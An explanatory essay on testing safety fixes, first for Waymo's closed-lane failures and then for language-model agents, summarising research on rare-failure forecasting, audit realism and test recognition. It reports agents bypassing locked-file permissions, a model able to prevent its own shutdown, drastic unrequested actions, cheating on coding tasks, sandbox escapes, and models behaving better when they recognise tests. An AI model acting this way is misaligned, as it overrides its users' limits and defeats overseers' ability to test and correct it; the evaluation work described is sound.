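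As in the invented comparison, a system can have a good overall record and still pose the danger that the DMV cited. The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Waymo's filings describe 24 events at closed ramps and lanes in 2026. Even if each event had carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5% chance of no collisions in all 24. The true risk could be higher still, because several cars entered the same closures and the events are therefore not independent.

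The published figures count the closures the cars entered but not the ones they passed correctly, so they do not show how often the cars get closures wrong. Eight entries among 1,000 closures would be a failure rate of 0.8%. Among 100,000 closures, the rate would be 0.008%, which might be better than many human drivers manage. A regulator deciding whether to lift the ban needs both counts.

### Testing a fix

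A fix for the closed lane has to work on closures that the engineers did not study. The evaluator should first rebuild the scene of the failure and run the old software in it. If the old version doesn't fail there, the rebuilt scene is missing something that contributed to the failure, and a pass by the new version would be little evidence that the fix works.

Testers then vary the scene widely. They change the size of the gap, the tape, the lighting, the traffic on the left and the car's speed, along with the kind of closure. Waymo's cars had trouble with ramp signs in Phoenix and with cones in the Bay Area, so cones alone would be too narrow. People who are not working on the fix should hold back some of the variants, including whole kinds of closure. Suppose the results for the invented car are as follows:

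| Test set | Old software enters | New software enters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 variants the engineers used | 200 | 5 |
| 300 held-back variants of the same kinds | 120 | 6 |
| 300 held-back variants with barrels or ramp signs | 120 | 60 |

The new software enters 1% of the closures the engineers worked with and 2% of similar ones, but still enters 20% of those marked with barrels or signs. The engineers have taught the car much more about rows of cones than about closed lanes in general. If they had tested only on their own 500 variants, they would have reported a 40-fold improvement.

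Held-back variants become less useful with repeated use. Once the engineers have seen the 60 failures, they can fix those particular scenes. Even if they see only the overall score, they may try 20 versions and pick one that happened to do well. Each new round of repairs therefore needs at least some fresh variants.

The new version also has to keep doing what the old one did correctly. Training that makes a car more cautious around cones could make it stop in a fast lane beside a few cones stored on the shoulder. Testers can run both versions on the same 100,000 scenarios and examine those where the results differ. If the new version passes 120 that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one passed, it passes 90 more overall. But if 25 of those 30 failures are sudden stops on a freeway, the update has reduced one hazard but introduced another. Methods such as differential adaptive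 stress testing can search for more scenarios that only the new version fails.

### Returning in stages

The developer tests a fix on simulated variants and staged lane closures before returning any cars to service. It can then put specialists behind the wheel, send out a few driverless cars, and expand the service by hours and by city. A specialist will usually take over before the car enters a closed lane, so almost any version would look perfect if testers counted only actual entries. They also have to replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done.

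The length of each stage should depend on how much evidence it needs to produce. By the rule of three, showing that the cars enter no more than one in 1,000 closures takes about 3,000 passes without an entry. A hundred cars might make 300 passes in a night, so the stage would take ten nights if every pass were an independent trial. If the cars passed the same 20 closures repeatedly, each night would provide only 20 independent trials, and the stage could take 150 nights. The developer could cut this to 30 nights by getting a list of planned closures from the road agency and sending cars to 100 different ones each night.

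Frequent software updates complicate this, because results from the earlier nights may not apply to a retrained network. Dutch officials have proposed an audited management system for AI in vehicles that would avoid the need to re-approve every model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Quick updates let a developer repair a known fault sooner, but they also leave less time to find a new fault before the next version arrives. Each version should at least have to pass tests on the held-back closures before it joins the fleet.

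### Setting the conditions for reversal

Before the system returns to service, the developer and the regulator should agree on what would cause it to be withdrawn again, because after an incident there will nearly always be a reason to think that this one was unusual. Proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers analyse every reported occurrence after release but would allow some analyses to end without corrective action. That is reasonable for individual events, since even a good car will fail occasionally, but it also makes it easy to explain away a series of failures one at a time.

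Suppose the fleet passes 500 different closures a week and the target is at most one entry in 10,000. In four weeks, a car that just meets the target has an expected 0.2 entries, while a car ten times worse has two. The chance that a rule withdraws each car within those four weeks is:

| Rule for withdrawing the car | Car that meets the target | Car ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| After one entry | 18% | 86% |
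| After two entries | 2% | 59% |

Withdrawing a version after one entry into a closed lane catches most bad versions, but it would also stop an acceptable one fairly often. Waiting for a second entry avoids most of these false alarms but exposes workers to a bad version for longer. A sensible compromise is to suspend driverless freeway trips after one entry, investigate, and withdraw the version if there is a second. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, which would have triggered either rule well before they entered three more on 9 November.

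Near misses can give an earlier warning. A European Commission paper tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But following distance would give no warning of an empty closed lane. For that hazard, the developer would do better to track the margin before the first cone and suspend the service if, say, the share of closures with a margin under ten metres doubles.

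California's DMV says its ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The DMV could make it much harder for Waymo to pass by luck by having road crews and highway patrol officers design the held-back tests, and by keeping the layouts from Waymo until its cars reach them.

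## Applying the procedure to software agents built on language models

A software agent combines a language model with a program that lets it use tools, such as a file editor, a command line or an email account. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, test coding agents that need to edit a file and find it locked against changes. The agent should stop and ask the user, but it might instead change the file's permissions and carry on, as a car might steer through a gap in the cones that close a lane.

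Hazard analysis carries over well to software agents. The losses might be a leaked password or a deleted database, and the four kinds of unsafe control action apply to "edit the file" as they do to "merge left". But nobody can list an agent's commands the way they can list a car's (steer, accelerate and brake), because an agent with a command line can write and run any program. Analysts can instead start from the things that need protection. Lim and Neo's check for the locked file counts any action that makes the file writable or changes its contents by another route, so they don't have to list the routes.

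General-purpose agents have no agreed operational design domain. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and book travel. A company that deploys an agent can create a narrower domain by limiting its tools, folders and tasks, and conventional permission software can enforce most of those limits. Evaluators should test the agent with the permissions it will have in use, because results for an agent that can only read files are weak evidence of how an agent that can delete them will behave.

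The nominal distribution is less stable for agents than for cars. Users give a more capable agent longer and harder tasks, and people who want to misuse it change their requests when the first ones fail, whereas new software in a car doesn't make road works more common. Records from one release therefore describe a somewhat different job from the one the next release will do, so evaluators need to report the release and date with any failure rate.

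An agent's fallback is usually simpler than a car's, since the agent can often stop and ask. Testers should still trigger it halfway through tasks such as moving a database, where stopping could leave the data split between two places.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one safe answer is weak evidence of safety. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with safety training. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

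Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. The method uses extreme value theory, as the extrapolation from near misses does for cars:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, measure the *elicitation probability* *p*, which is the chance that one response shows the bad behaviour.
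3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit the straight line ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b* to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, where *S* = 1/*n*.

The last step gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and converting this score back gives a forecast of exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))) for the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.

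Suppose testers give a coding agent 1,000 tasks that involve locked files. On the worst task, the agent bypasses the lock once in 10,000 runs. On the tenth worst, it does so once in a million, and the eight in between lie on the same line. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −19.5, and the forecast for larger numbers of tasks is:

| Tasks | Chance of a bypass on the worst task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
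| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Running each of the 1,000 test tasks once would have about a 0.02% chance of showing a bypass. Adding up the risks along the line gives about a 10% chance of a bypass for 100,000 tasks run once each.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that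 fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

A second experiment is more like a test of agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it two-option questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. In cases where no instructions in the test set made the model more likely to choose the bad option than the other one, the forecast of the bad option's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. Choosing an option in a quiz is still different from taking the action with real tools.

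The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ. This assumption is probably the weakest one for an agent whose users change their requests after each release.

The locked-file example also assumes testers can measure a probability of one in a million. Jones and colleagues mostly did this by calculating how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence. An agent can bypass a lock in many ways over many steps, so testers would have to run each task millions of times or use importance sampling. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure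 Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make failures common by reversing the change that safety training made to the model's output probabilities. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Outside evaluators often lack the access to the model that both methods need. Both papers also study fairly short outputs, and over hundreds of steps the sampling weights could become as unequal as they do in long driving sequences.

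### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecast from the highest test scores can fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a kind that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

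They propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they apply only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score. In a trial that used a single fixed split and did not restrict the adjustments, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

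In the first main experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract it made up 0.32% of each task set, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut the squared error by a factor of less than six, although it lowered the highest risk about as much. In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps, which appeared in about 0.15% of layouts. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to perform well. Adding a correction learned from the training tasks raised these factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

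Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a version that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on the password task and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which means the error itself roughly halved.

These results are promising for known kinds of rare failure. The training sets already contained the optimised prompts and the traps, so the experiments don't show that the forecast would hold for a kind of task absent from those sets. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters. The password score covered only the first word fragment of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. Evaluators should ask for a similar check whenever a developer has trained a model on the score the evaluators plan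 to use.

### Generating test situations

Language models can write test situations for agents, as they can for cars. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. A model called the auditor receives a short brief, plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the agent's behaviour.

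An invented office or code base can contain odd details that reveal it is a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one. A rate near 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell them apart.

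Researchers have raised the rate in several ways. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor draft several versions of each message, then had a copy of the tested model criticise them and pick the most realistic. Lim and Neo cut off real coding sessions partway through and had the auditor continue them.

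| Study | Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Lim and Neo | Three models together | 29% | 42% |

The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Real sessions scored 43% in Lim and Neo's comparison, so their continued sessions were almost indistinguishable from real ones. That comparison used only ten source sessions. Much of each continued transcript was real, but the tested agent sees the same real text.

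Realistic prompts and tools don't help much if the task itself is suspicious. When Kissane and colleagues tested a model that could prevent its own shutdown, using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the brief raised it to 15%, and then adding the real prompts and tools raised it to 19.3%. Making tests more realistic can also move them away from the behaviour testers want to study. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' work on GPT-5.5, the score for how well the tests followed their briefs fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

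Asking a model to rate realism directly is less reliable. Kissane and colleagues found that a model asked to do this sometimes confidently classed real coding sessions as tests. *SchemeArena* reports that a model rated the paper's generated scenarios 3.21 out of 4 on average. People who checked 40 of them gave similar ratings on most points, but only 2.70 for whether the task was solvable. Solvability matters because an agent's failure at an impossible task may reveal nothing about its safety.

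Lim and Neo ran 900 continued sessions on three models. The behaviour under test appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending mostly on the situation. As with failure searches on cars, these figures don't measure how often failures occur in real use. When written project instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing file permissions, two of the models stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes continued.

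In 2026, some agents under test reached real outside systems because the isolation around the tests was faulty. Testers should therefore check the isolation with a harmless program before each series of runs, give the agent only fake credentials, and stop the run automatically if anything gets out.

### When the model recognises a test

Training can teach a model to behave well in situations that look like tests without teaching it to behave the same way elsewhere. Such a model could pass every test and still fail in use. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation may be a test, and evaluators can count these cases to get a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests. The true rate may be higher, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

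When Ahlqvist and colleagues rewrote tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 to be more realistic, the average score for written suspicion of being tested fell from 24 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the average score for concerning behaviour rose from 23 to 36 on the same scale. Reduced recognition of the tests may not explain the whole rise, since the rewriting also made harmful requests subtler.

The effect doesn't always go in that direction. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell in the more realistic tests. Much of its earlier score came from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests left out the dramatic situations that triggered them. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. Evaluators therefore cannot correct test results with a standard factor.

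The failure rate measured in tests can be far too low if the model recognises the tests. If it recognises a share *t* of them and never fails in those, a true failure rate of *r* is measured as (1 − *t*)*r*. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. But if the agent recognised 90% of the runs as tests, only 300 were informative and the limit is 1%. If it recognised all of them, the results set no upper limit.

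Importance sampling does not remove this error, because its weights correct for how often testers drew each response, not for how the model would have responded outside a test. Jones and colleagues' forecast may be especially vulnerable because it depends on the ten riskiest queries, and the riskiest requests are often the ones that look most like tests.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model respond to past conversations with the users' identities removed. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that the model then shows signs of recognising a test about as often as it does in ordinary use. Past conversations still omit the kinds of requests that users will first make of the new release. A developer can check for this after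 release by comparing, for each kind of task, the failure rate it predicted with the rate in samples of actual use. Outside evaluators rarely have access to such records, and nobody may be collecting them for models that anyone can download and run.
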